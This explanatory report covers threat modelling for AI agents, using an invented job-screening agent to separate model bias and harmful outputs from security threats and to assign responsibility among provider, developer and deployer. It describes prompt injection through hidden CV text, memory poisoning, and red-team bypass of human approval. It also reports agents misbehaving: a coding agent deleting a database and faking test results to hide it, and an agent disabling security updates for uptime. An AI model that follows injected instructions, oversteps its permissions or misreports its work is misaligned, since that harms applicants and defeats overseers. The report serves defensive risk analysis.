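# Bias, harmful outputs and security threats in AI agents: what belongs in the threat model, where to fix it and who is responsible

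## The model, the agent built on it, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program that produces text, chooses a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as databases and email. Organisations use agents to file expenses, answer customers, patch computers and sort job applications. This exposes them to two kinds of risk. The model may treat groups of people differently or produce abusive text even when nobody is trying to make it do so, and people may attack the agent to get at its data, tools or permissions. Threat modelling, the long-established method security teams use to think about attackers, works much better for attacks than for the model's own faults.

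The rest of this report uses one invented example. A firm receives 2,000 job applications a month and screens them with an agent that runs on a model the firm bought. The agent reads each application, queries a database of applicants, ranks the candidates and sends rejection emails. Three things go wrong. The agent ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified applicants from other groups. It sends one applicant an insulting rejection email. Another applicant submits a CV containing a hidden instruction, in white text on a white page, for the agent to release other applicants' data.

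### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating until it has finished or has to ask a person. In the screening agent, the loop would run roughly as follows. The software gives the model one long text containing the firm's instructions, the job description and a CV. The model replies with more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a database query in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce the next step, perhaps a score or an email.

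So the model never touches the database itself. It only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. The instructions and the CV reach the model as a single stream of text. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* contrasts this with traditional software, which treats untrusted input as data. A language model may act on a sentence in a CV as if the firm had written it. Security people call this prompt injection.

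Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails (checks that block, change or flag what goes in or out), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its counterparts in four other countries also name memory, external data sources and privileges. These seven parts are enough for the screening agent.

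| Part | In the screening agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model the firm bought | The provider |
| Instructions | Standing text with the ranking criteria and the tone for emails | The developer writes it, the deployer often adjusts it |
| Memory | Notes from earlier steps or earlier applicants | The developer |
| Retrieved data | CVs, job descriptions, database records | The deployer picks the sources, but applicants write the CVs |
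| Tools | Database query, email | The developer connects them, the deployer switches them on |
| Permissions | Which records the agent may read, whom it may email | The deployer decides, the developer enforces |
| Human reviewers | Recruiters who check rankings or approve emails | The deployer |

Some rows carry more risk than they seem to. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software builders, separates memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists in its guide *Agentic AI* (2025). With persistent memory, a false note from one applicant's file can affect how the agent treats the next. Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A screening agent that can read the whole applicant database has the same flaw. Human review becomes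 less reliable as volume grows. Anthropic notes that people sometimes tune out repeated approval requests, and 2,000 applications a month is about 90 every working day.

### Provider, developer and deployer

The provider trains and supplies the model. The developer builds the agent on the model. The deployer, which in the example is the firm, uses the agent on its own customers, staff or applicants. If the firm's own engineers wrote the agent, the firm is also the developer. These are working definitions, not the legal ones.

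The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, describes a case very close to that of the hidden-text CV. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the provider responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The developer is responsible for the guardrails, the input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident procedure. The cloud company that hosts the system is responsible for isolating it from other customers. Whether or not this is a good way to assign blame, it is a fair account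 of who controls what, since each party is responsible for things it can change.

Other schemes divide the roles further. CoSAI itself names eight, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts with five. A deployer who sees the word "provider" in a contract should check which scheme the drafter meant.

### Where bias and harmful outputs come from

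The phrase "base model" has two meanings. People who build applications mean the finished general-purpose model underneath. CoSAI uses the phrase this way when it makes the provider accountable for the base model's weaknesses, and so does this report. Researchers usually mean a model at an earlier stage, before the provider has trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, which is called a "pretrained model" from here on. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions by language models, reports its results under the headings "Base" and "Post-train", and the model the firm bought would belong under "Post-train".

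Providers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text contains insults, stereotypes and subtler patterns, such as which names appear with which occupations, and a model that predicts the text well has learned them all. In post-training, the provider uses example answers, ratings and rewards to train the model to follow instructions and refuse to produce abuse. This generally makes harmful text rarer, but it doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining, and the examples and ratings introduce biases of their own.

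How much each stage contributes depends on what one measures. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Its experiments combined two model families, OLMo and T5, with different sets of instruction data. The resulting models had biases more like those of models with the same pretraining than those of models with the same instruction data. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower bias, in which a model repeatedly gives the same answer to a question that has many acceptable ones. They put 4,442 questions to one open model at four stages of its training. The share of questions with a fixed answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end of post-training, but most of the added fixed answers disappeared when the researchers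 moved the question into an everyday scenario. The share of questions whose fixed answer persisted rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

Neither result concerns discrimination between people. In hiring, post-training appears to play a larger part. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares 20 instruction-tuned (post-trained) models with 9 pretrained ones. Every instruction-tuned model favoured women over otherwise identical men, and all but two favoured Black candidates, while the pooled results show a penalty for disabled candidates. The pretrained models showed weaker preferences, but they also barely responded to candidates' qualifications, so they may have been closer to guessing than to judging fairly. *Monocultural Biases* also finds that post-training moved decisions towards Black and female candidates. It moved them away from candidates over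 40 as well, and that shift was more than twice as large as either of the others.

The firm therefore can't work out from general knowledge which group its model will mark down. The invented agent disadvantages one ethnic group, but a real one might favour that group and penalise older or disabled applicants. A polite answer to a direct question wouldn't settle it either. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews literature suggesting that post-training often reduces explicit bias while implicit bias may persist.

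A deployer inherits these tendencies because they lie in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and a buyer usually uses the model unchanged. ASD's ACSC likewise says that an agent inherits its language model's vulnerabilities to attack. An agent can also act on the tendencies. A chatbot that is biased about applicants produces a biased paragraph for somebody to read, whereas the screening agent rejects applicants because of the same bias. Rare faults also add up. If one rejection email in a thousand were insulting, the firm would send up to two insulting emails a month.

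### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modelling means examining a system methodically, ideally before release, to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Fifteen practitioners wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, whose *What is threat modeling?* sets out four questions to guide this work. One of them, the consultant Adam Shostack, had refined the questions between 2006 and 2014, and he explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024).

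The first question is "What are we working on?", which teams often answer with a data flow diagram. The firm's diagram would show CVs from strangers entering the model's input alongside the firm's instructions, then leading to database queries and outgoing mail. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can most easily change what it is currently working on.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack deliberately worded it plainly to allow more kinds of answer and avoid debates about what counts as a threat. Many teams use an aid to answer it. The best known is STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Another is the kill chain, which breaks an attack into successive steps.

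The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. With the hidden-text CV, the firm could mitigate the risk by scanning CVs for invisible text, or come close to eliminating it by cutting off the agent's access to other applicants' records. It could also accept the risk, or transfer it by buying insurance.

Shostack words the fourth question as "Did we do a good job?", while the Manifesto's version is whether the job was good enough. Shostack accepts that the softer version suits beginners but thinks it distracts from the long run, when a team can check whether later tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems.

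### Harm without an attacker

Shostack's second question is broad, but most teams bring a narrower idea of security to it. The *information security* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces a US legal definition: protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. These three aims are called the security triad, and *CIA Triad*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines each one. Confidentiality preserves authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity guards information against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access. For the firm, these mean that applicants don't see each other's files, nobody tampers with the scores, and the system works in the week before a deadline.

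The hidden-text CV fits every part of the scheme because an attacker has a goal, a way in and a target asset. If the agent obeys the text, confidentiality fails, a threat classified in STRIDE as information disclosure.

The lower ranks don't fit the OpenSSF definition. Nobody broke in, the agent read only records it had permission to read, nobody altered them, and the ranking arrived on time. Calling the skewed ranking corrupt information doesn't make it an integrity failure, because integrity in that definition concerns improper changes to information, and this ranking was skewed from the moment the model produced it. The insulting email is just as hard to fit, since the agent had permission to write to that applicant.

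A biased ranking by an authorised agent working on authorised data falls outside the definition of a threat in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. Under that definition, a threat does its damage through unauthorised access to information, through its destruction, disclosure or modification, or through denial of service, and the ranking involves none of these. It would not be excluded for lacking an attacker, because NIST's sources of threat include human error, equipment failure and natural disaster, or for the harm it does, because NIST counts damage to individuals and to an organisation's reputation.

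Definitions of threat modelling lean further towards the attacker. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, and OWASP describes it as analysing a system from an adversarial perspective. The Manifesto ties the practice to security and privacy but warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates unintentional failures from deliberate attacks partly because they call for different methods, such as robustness testing for failures and adversarial modelling for attacks. Microsoft concedes that traditional threat models often overlook the reinforcement of bias, and people disagree about whether to widen them.

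The mismatch also affects how a team estimates risk. For attacks, NIST bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and the firm would have nothing to enter under any of the three for the biased ranking. For accidents, NIST uses historical evidence of how often an event occurs, but the lower ranks are hard to treat as an event. In any single ranking, there may be a plausible reason for placing one candidate fourteenth and another ninth. The harm becomes visible only when somebody compares groups of similarly qualified people across hundreds of applications, and neither STRIDE nor the triad would prompt anyone to make that comparison.

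## Whether bias and harmful outputs belong in an agent's threat model

A firm that threat-models its screening agent will usually start from a published list of threats. These lists differ on whether bias counts as a threat, largely because they were written for different purposes. By choosing a list, a security engineer may therefore set the scope of the whole firm's threat model without noticing.

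### Where the published lists draw the line

The December 2025 version of OWASP's agentic guide is limited to 17 threats (T1 to T17) that are new with agents or take a new form in them. For the rest, it refers readers to six other lists, including OWASP's own lists for web applications and language-model applications. The guide doesn't describe those threats again, but OWASP calls it "imperative" to cover them in one's own threat model.

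Bias is among the risks the guide leaves to other lists, since a model can be biased without being part of an agent. The guide mentions bias only in connection with human reviewers. It recommends that operators log when people override the agent and study the pattern for signs of bias or misalignment. For the screening agent, that would mean examining the rankings that recruiters changed. This would miss any bias the recruiters didn't notice, because they would have left those rankings unchanged.

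One of the six other lists is the AI Exchange, a separate project of the same organisation, which is more explicit about fairness. OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the Exchange, separates risks *to* AI, such as attacks, from risks *by* AI, such as threats to fairness and safety, and tells organisations to govern both. The chapter includes a control named "unwanted bias testing", but states that bias detection "is not a security concern" except that an attack on the model can cause bias. It lists discrimination under compliance, among non-security matters. Another OWASP project, the AI Testing Guide, instead puts fairness assessments alongside tests of resistance to attack, according to ICT Frame's *OWASP Unveils AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's recommendations on bias therefore vary by project.

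The agentic guide also covers harm that arises without an attacker. OWASP describes threat T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, as arising "without direct malicious input", when an agent misreads its goal or pursues it by forbidden means. In one example, a home-security agent approves suspicious access requests because refusing them would annoy the user. But the guide is inconsistent. Its longer description of T7 begins with attackers, as does its T7 example for an office assistant. Its section on supply-chain attacks, meanwhile, describes an incident without an attacker, in which a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure.

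The firm's biased ranking does not fit T7 well. The firm could argue that it asked for the best candidates and got something else, but OWASP has in mind behaviour that emerges from an agent's reasoning about how to reach a goal. A team could also apply every remedy OWASP proposes, such as human confirmation for high-risk actions and techniques for detecting deception, without ever comparing two groups of applicants.

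Some threat models are narrower still. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an open-source agent that people command through messaging apps. It places the model's weights, along with the hardware and the operating system, in the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that an analysis assumes to be sound. It therefore leaves out attacks on the weights and concentrates on malicious web pages, plugins and fellow users of the same system. Trusting the weights in this sense means assuming that nobody has corrupted them, not that the model is fair. Even so, such an analysis can't include a model's unfairness as delivered among its findings, though it can include cases where an agent goes wrong by itself. In one case study, a request for a basic security check led the agent, through steps that each looked justifiable, to change the firewall and stop services until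 nobody could reach the system.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, sets out a method called MAESTRO. It splits an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model at the bottom to the marketplace of agents at the top, and lists threats for each. Inherited bias should be in the bottom layer, but the six threats listed there are all attacks, such as copying the model or poisoning its training data. Bias appears in higher layers, mostly as something an attacker causes by corrupting data or manipulating human feedback. Only one entry treats bias as a fault in its own right. It concerns AI agents used as security tools, and Huang worries that they will protect some computer systems less than others.

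Microsoft's list is the broadest of those written by security specialists. In April 2025 its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before others do, published 27 ways in which agents fail. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, divides them into security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which harm users or society. Its example of a safety failure is a built-in bias that gives one group of users worse service. The taxonomy also separates failures that only agents have from those already known in other AI systems. It includes bias among the known failures that become more important in agents because of their impact or likelihood, and advises engineers to use the list in their ordinary threat modelling.

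The list covers less bias than this suggests, because Bryan and colleagues leave out whatever an agent merely inherits from its model, unless the agent adds something new. Two entries on bias meet this condition. One covers agents that store a user's prejudices in memory and later repeat them, as well as biased agents that pass their bias to others. The other covers agents that weigh people's claims against each other, such as a calendar agent with no set priorities that favours staff in the United States, so that colleagues elsewhere get the inconvenient hours. The job applicants' lower ranks fit this entry fairly well, although Bryan and colleagues were thinking of an agent's users, and applicants aren't users. The insulting email doesn't fit any entry; the closest one covers harmful language in the messages that agents send one another, which a user may see when reading the logs.

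Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven categories to the list after twelve months of red-teaming deployed agents. All seven concern attacks, through routes such as components, interfaces and other agents. A red team looks for a chain of steps that ends in something damaging, so it won't find a small difference in rankings across 2,000 applications. The lack of a new bias category therefore doesn't show that bias had become less of a problem.

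The 2026 joint guidance from the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom covers threats to agents, vulnerabilities in them, and risks from an agent's own behaviour, such as when an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies tell operators to monitor agents for "indicators of bias" and warn that agents working together can amplify it. But for threat modelling they recommend taxonomies such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A firm that followed this advice exactly would monitor for bias without having first decided which groups to compare or how large a gap should concern it.

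NIST's generative AI profile lists harmful bias and hateful content alongside information security and data privacy among its twelve risks, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, a summary of the profile and NIST's general framework for AI risk. The profile, published in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, July 2024), is a voluntary companion to that general framework. It can more easily cover this range because it is for people who manage an organisation's risks in general and doesn't prescribe a method for modelling threats.

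The profile may change. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, reported in March 2026 that certain language was due to be removed but that the provision on evaluating bias and fairness remained. NIST had not published version 2.0 by May. In June its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the generative AI profile, and NIST had begun work on a separate profile for critical infrastructure. Deployers can use the current generative AI profile, but any contract that cites it should give the version's date.

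### Reasons to keep bias out

One reason to analyze bias and security separately is that they require different expertise. To trace how a sentence in a CV could reach the applicant database, a firm needs somebody who understands permissions and queries. To test whether the agent marks down applicants from an ethnic group, it needs enough matched applications to rule out chance, and some knowledge of discrimination law. Few people can do both well, so it makes sense to give the two analyses to different people, but that is a poor reason to keep the results in different places. Security and responsible-AI specialists both helped with the reviews behind the Microsoft red team's taxonomy, and the findings went into one table.

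The security bodies no longer insist that a threat have an attacker. Their documents include the home-security agent, the agent that switches off updates and the runaway firewall check, none of which needs one. The absence of an adversary is therefore not enough to exclude bias, though it looks like a more principled objection because the lower ranks fit the usual definitions of a threat so badly. In each of the documented cases, however, a person reading the log could point to the moment when the agent did a particular wrong thing, which isn't possible with a biased ranking.

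So the distinction that matters for choosing a method is probably whether one can recognise the failure in a single run, and intent matters less. On that test the insulting email sits closer to the attacks than to the lower ranks. Anybody who reads it can see what is wrong with it, and a filter could stop it on the way out. (Some failures are harder to place than these three, and the next section takes them case by case.)

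A firm that can't retrain the model it bought can still act on bias in the agent's ranking. It can try another model, have the agent summarise applications without ranking them, or leave the decision to recruiters, though how well these measures work is a separate question. Some might still object that a security finding should lead to a fix, that the entry for bias might stay open for as long as the agent runs, and that people stop reading lists full of such entries. The same reasoning would exclude prompt injection, because a deployer can't repair the model's weakness to that either. Bryan and colleagues call prompt injection through outside content potentially the most significant failure of agents, and nobody proposes to drop it from the threat model. Security teams limit what a successful injection can reach, which is comparable to the firm's options for the ranking.

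The remaining objection, that priorities get diluted, is harder to answer. A team with two days for a review and a list of 17 threats will not do better work if somebody adds bias, rudeness and false statements to the list. OWASP had a related concern when it decided not to build its guide on an existing methodology. It thought methodologies can deter newcomers, and that MAESTRO in particular covers older threats as well as the agentic ones OWASP wanted to explain.

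Attacks can also draw attention away from bias, and on a shared list bias seems more likely to be neglected. A red-teamer can show managers another applicant's file on the screen, while the person responsible for fairness has a difference between two percentages, with a margin of error, after several months of data. Microsoft's experience is at least consistent with this. Its list started with two pillars, but a year later every addition concerned attacks, and the examples Microsoft chose when recalling the original list all came from the security pillar. One update by one company is thin evidence, and it may only reflect that a red team did the work. Still, it suggests that a firm that puts both kinds of risk on one list should set aside separate time for fairness.

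### Reasons to put it in

Whether a harm counts as bias or a security failure makes little difference to the applicant. Bryan and colleagues imagine an agent that helps with performance reviews by reading a store of feedback from colleagues. An employee finds that the store accepts entries from anyone, adds a lot of praise, and gets a better review than the work deserved. This is a security failure, but it results in an unfair judgement about people, much as a biased model would. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a security breach. Oddly, this makes bias a security problem only if somebody manipulated the model to produce it, even though a model that was biased from the start may reject exactly the same applicants.

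Treating the two risks separately makes some sense because they need different remedies. Closing the feedback store to outsiders does not remove a preference in the model, and a fairer model will still be influenced by planted praise. But the shared harm justifies showing both risks to the same manager, who will have to answer the rejected applicant's complaint in either case.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that corrupted training data can bias an agent's decisions, as does Huang. An attacker can also corrupt the agent's memory. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, which made the agent refuse a harmless request. Similarly, hidden text in a CV could make the screening agent store a note saying that certificates from a certain college are often forged. If most of that college's graduates belong to one ethnic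 group, the agent will rank that group lower, and to an outsider this will look like a bias that came with the model. A recruiter could produce the same effect without intending to attack the system, by making prejudiced remarks to an agent that remembers them, a route Bryan and colleagues describe in their entry on bias amplification. Whoever investigates the lower ranks has to know about all these causes and check the agent's memory.

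The security team can therefore use fairness measurements to help detect attacks. OWASP's *Input threats*, another chapter of the AI Exchange, includes bias test results among the signals that security monitoring should use, because a model that starts to malfunction may be under attack. A gap between groups that has existed since launch most likely came from the model or the firm's instructions, but one that appears within a week, with no change to either, is worth reporting to the security team.

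Some controls address both bias and security, and a firm with a separate plan for each may count on the same control twice. Logging is one such control. In another scenario from Bryan and colleagues, an agent helps decide employees' annual rewards, some of them sue for discrimination, and the organisation can't explain its decisions because it never recorded how the agent reached them. A security team would need largely the same records to reconstruct what the hidden-text CV did. Human review also serves both purposes. Microsoft's red team exploited human-approval bypass more consistently than any other failure, partly by wearing reviewers out with requests. A firm may be relying on the same few busy recruiters to notice skewed rankings under its fairness plan and strange emails under its security plan.

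Apart from the memory attack on OpenClaw and the red-team findings, these combinations are scenarios rather than incidents, and none of these sources estimates how often an attack makes a working agent discriminate. The combinations are a reason to link entries to one another and share evidence between teams, but they don't show that one method could find everything.

The remaining argument concerns risks that nobody owns, which the firm can test by following the references. The security team opens OWASP's agentic guide, which leaves bias to other lists. One of these, the AI Exchange, assigns discrimination to compliance. The compliance officer checks OWASP's list of non-security matters and finds a process for reviewing datasets to prevent bias, but the firm has no training datasets because it bought the model. The officer writes "not applicable, see provider", which is a defensible reading.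 The agent then goes live without anyone having compared the rankings, even though everyone followed the guidance.

A careful reader of the AI Exchange would have avoided this. OWASP also recommends an impact analysis for every AI project, including whether the organisation can sufficiently mitigate unwanted bias against protected groups, and it tells organisations to give every control an owner. So separation can work if whoever excludes bias from the threat model writes down the name of the person who takes it over. A company with a responsible-AI team can probably manage that. In a smaller firm, the security review may be the only review an agent gets before launch, and anything it leaves out would then go unexamined. This is especially likely if the firm follows the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners to handle AI security within its existing cyber security framework and builds nothing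 else. For such a firm, the question of who owns bias seems decisive, and it favours including bias in the threat model in some form.

### The screening agent under three scopes

Suppose first that the firm limits its threat model to attacks. The team examines the hidden-text CV thoroughly. It matches OWASP's entries on tool misuse (T2) and on manipulating an agent's goals (T6), and the team will quickly ask why an agent that scores one application can read all the others. The team doesn't consider the lower ranks or the insulting email. This omission is less dangerous than how others read the result, because a manager who hears that the agent "passed its review" may not ask what the review covered.

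Suppose the firm puts everything into one threat model and gives it to the same security engineers. They can handle the insulting email reasonably well by generating a few thousand rejection emails, counting the bad ones and putting a filter in front of the mail tool. But they handle the lower ranks badly. Somebody writes "model may be biased", rates the risk high, enters "use reputable provider" as the mitigation and moves on. That could be worse than leaving bias out, because the firm now has a document that appears to show it dealt with the problem.

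The middle course is to keep one risk register and fill it from two analyses. A risk register is a list of risks, what the organisation is doing about each one and who owns it. OWASP suggests a format for compliance records that would work with little change: the requirement, whether it applies, the risk, the control, the control's owner, the evidence that the control works, and the date or state of the last review. The evidence field would have exposed the weakness of "use reputable provider", because there is nothing to put in that field.

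The security analysis starts from the data flow diagram. At each step between an applicant's text and the tools, the team looks for a control that would stop an attack. The analysis produces a set of attack paths.

The fairness analysis starts from the decisions the agent makes about people. Someone with recruitment expertise lists who is affected, how a wrong decision would harm them, which groups to compare, and how large a gap between those groups would make the firm act. The analysis ends with measured rates and their uncertainty. It can use the same diagram, which shows where the agent makes decisions and where a person could still change them.

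| Risk | Analysis | What goes in as likelihood | Evidence that the control works | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranks for one ethnic group | Fairness | Measured gap between matched applications | Repeat measurements after each change of model or instructions | Head of recruitment |
| Insulting rejection email | Fairness, with a filter from security | Rate in a large sample of generated emails | Number caught and number missed in a test set | Head of recruitment |
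| Hidden instruction in a CV | Security | Judgement about attackers and what they can reach | Attempted attacks that fail, access rights checked against need | Head of security |
| False or prejudiced note in the agent's memory | Both | Judgement for planted notes, a count for the rest | Regular inspection of stored notes | Head of security, who informs recruitment |

Here, "owners" means only the people inside the firm who maintain an entry in the threat model. A later section covers how the firm, the developer and the provider divide the work.

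There is a case for using a single method instead of two. ASD’s ACSC and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering technique, and propose using it for safety and security together. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the process, and then looks for actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances. For the firm, one loss would be that a qualified applicant misses a job because of ethnicity, and the dangerous action would be to send out rejections before anybody has compared results across groups. Another loss would be that a stranger gets an applicant's file, and the dangerous action would be to release a record without checking who asked. STPA doesn't have to start from an attacker, so it avoids the difficulty that STRIDE has with bias. The firm would still have to compare results across groups to find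 out whether its own agent is biased. A firm that already knows STPA could use it to organise the register. One that doesn't can start with three questions that don't presuppose an attacker, which Microsoft recommends asking about each category in its taxonomy: can it occur in this system, under what conditions, and does the firm have a control that would detect or prevent it?

The single list causes trouble when organisations sort the register. They commonly multiply likelihood by impact and work down from the highest score. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 monthly applicants belong to the disadvantaged ethnic group, and that the agent puts forward 10% of other applicants but only 8% of equally qualified members of this group. Then 24 of them go forward each month instead of 30. Six people lose their chance every month, or 72 a year, and nobody can say which people they were. The hidden-text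 CV might never arrive, but a single successful attack could expose every record the agent can read, which after a year is up to 24,000 applications. A score that puts these two risks on one scale mostly reflects the arbitrary numbers somebody chose for "likely" and "severe". It makes more sense to rank each kind of risk separately, give each its own share of the time, and have the manager responsible for the agent look at the top of both rankings together.

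That manager should also ask whether the agent ought to be doing this job, a question left out of threat models that cover only attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and rejecting job applicants is hard to describe that way. OWASP's impact analysis also includes the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. If the firm lets the agent summarise applications and draft emails, while recruiters make the decisions and press send, the model's bias no longer rejects anyone by itself, although a slanted summary can still sway the recruiter. A recruiter sees the insulting email before the applicant does, and the hidden instruction can no longer get data out through the mail tool. This one design change improves three rows of the register but takes up recruiters' time, which the firm is more likely to accept if the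 three rows are on the same page.

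## Telling a model failure from a security threat, case by case

When the screening agent fails in a new way, somebody has to decide who should work on it. A model-level failure is a harmful tendency that comes with the model and appears without any attacker. A system-level threat is a way to harm the agent's data, tools, permissions or availability through the software and connections around the model. Many failures of agents have something of both, and a team can argue for a long time about which one a failure "really" is. Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

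1. Does the harm need an adversary?
2. Does it persist when the same model runs alone, without tools or outside data?
3. What do people lose: confidentiality, integrity, availability, or fair and safe treatment?
4. Who is able to change the cause?

### Answering the questions

To decide whether a harm needs an adversary, the team can imagine that everyone involved is honest, including the applicants, the recruiters, the tool suppliers and the people who collected the model's training data. If the harm would still happen, it doesn't need an adversary. Asking whether an adversary *could* cause it is less useful, because an attacker could cause almost anything on the firm's risk register, including the lower ranks.

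To test the model alone, the team takes the same version, disconnects the database, email tool and memory, and gives the model a one-line instruction and some CVs that the team wrote itself. If the model still ranks one ethnic group lower, the tendency came with the model. If the gap disappears, the cause lies in the firm's instructions, the stored notes, the retrieved records or the tools, and the team can put these back one at a time to find it. In a data leak case, the model can't release anything without tools, but the team can still see whether it responds to an instruction inside a CV by requesting access to the database.

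The team has to add fair and safe treatment to the three security properties because the lower ranks and the insulting email don't fit under any of those three. A failure can damage several properties at once, and the team should note who is harmed in each case, since it may be an applicant, the firm or a stranger.

The last question asks who can change the cause, not who is to blame. The firm is responsible to its applicants for a biased ranking, but it can't retrain the model. If only someone outside the firm can change a cause, the entry should also list something the firm can do in the meantime.

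For some failures, all the answers support the same classification. The lower ranks need no adversary, persist in the model alone, deny applicants fair treatment, and have a cause that only the provider can change. The eavesdropping tested in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. Encryption hides the content of the messages between a person and an agent but not their size and timing, which differ between, say, an agent that searches the web and one that draws pictures. A classifier trained on these patterns identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. The paper also reports an attempt to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing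 among the 12 groups.

This harm requires an eavesdropper, who learns information people meant to keep confidential. It mostly disappears when the model only chats, because the eavesdropper then learns little beyond the length and frequency of the conversations. Whoever designs how the service sends its data should fix it, since making the model fairer or more polite would not reduce the leak.

### What to record when the answers disagree

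The answers can disagree because they concern different things: the people around the agent, the model, the person harmed, and control over the cause. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may unintentionally repeat personal data that it memorised in training. Such a leak breaches confidentiality, the most traditional concern in security, but it needs no adversary and its cause is already in the model.

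The team should record all four answers, with the evidence for each, rather than go with the majority. It should then write a separate line for every cause it has found. The hidden-text CV gets one line for the model's tendency to obey text in a CV, which the provider can reduce, and another for the agent's access to other applicants' records, which the developer and the firm can cut off. If the team filed the case only as a model failure, it might wait for the provider to fix it, and if it filed the case only as a system threat, it might not think to repeat the test when the provider released a new version of the model.

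Some answers will be "unknown", and the team should record them that way in the register. If it investigates a gap between groups and finds no sign of tampering, it should write "no adversary found", which leaves open the possibility that somebody planted the bias. It should also record the model version and the test CVs, or nobody will be able to check the answer later.

### How published schemes sort the same failures

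In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff use intent to distinguish a model failure from a security threat, and they support this with a good argument from how computers send messages. Random noise can corrupt a message, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver computes again and compares. This works against noise but not against a person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against deliberate changes takes a code that depends on a secret key. The right defence therefore depends on whether somebody meant to corrupt the message, even when deliberate and accidental corruption look identical to the receiver.

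Intent is less helpful with misuse, which Lin, Sun and Shroff treat as both a safety and a security problem. They use the term in the safety sense when a user relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and in the security sense when an attacker forces a chatbot to write malicious code. Readers of a risk register therefore learn very little from the word "misuse" unless the entry also states who did what.

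*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by origin. Endogenous threats come from flaws within the agent and include biased values and hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Exogenous threats come from outside adversaries and include prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. Interaction threats arise when an agent interacts with its tools, its surroundings or other agents.

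The categories overlap. Xu and colleagues list poisoning an agent's knowledge base as an exogenous threat, but they also list attackers contaminating a knowledge source as an endogenous one. They also count as endogenous a shopping agent that favours the products advertisers promote, even though the advertisers want that outcome. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a single list, because a poisoned knowledge base involves both an agent that trusts its sources and a person who exploits that trust.

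Xu and colleagues deal with part of the problem by adding a layer of six mechanisms, such as the failure to separate instructions from data. They advise readers to identify the mechanism behind a threat and then its origin, which comes close to recording two answers. This approach works well for prompt injection but badly for the lower-ranked threats. Their mapping attributes biased values mainly to small errors that build up over a long task, but the screening agent can mark an applicant down in one step. Although they also trace biased values to pretraining, none of the six mechanisms describes a preference learned there.

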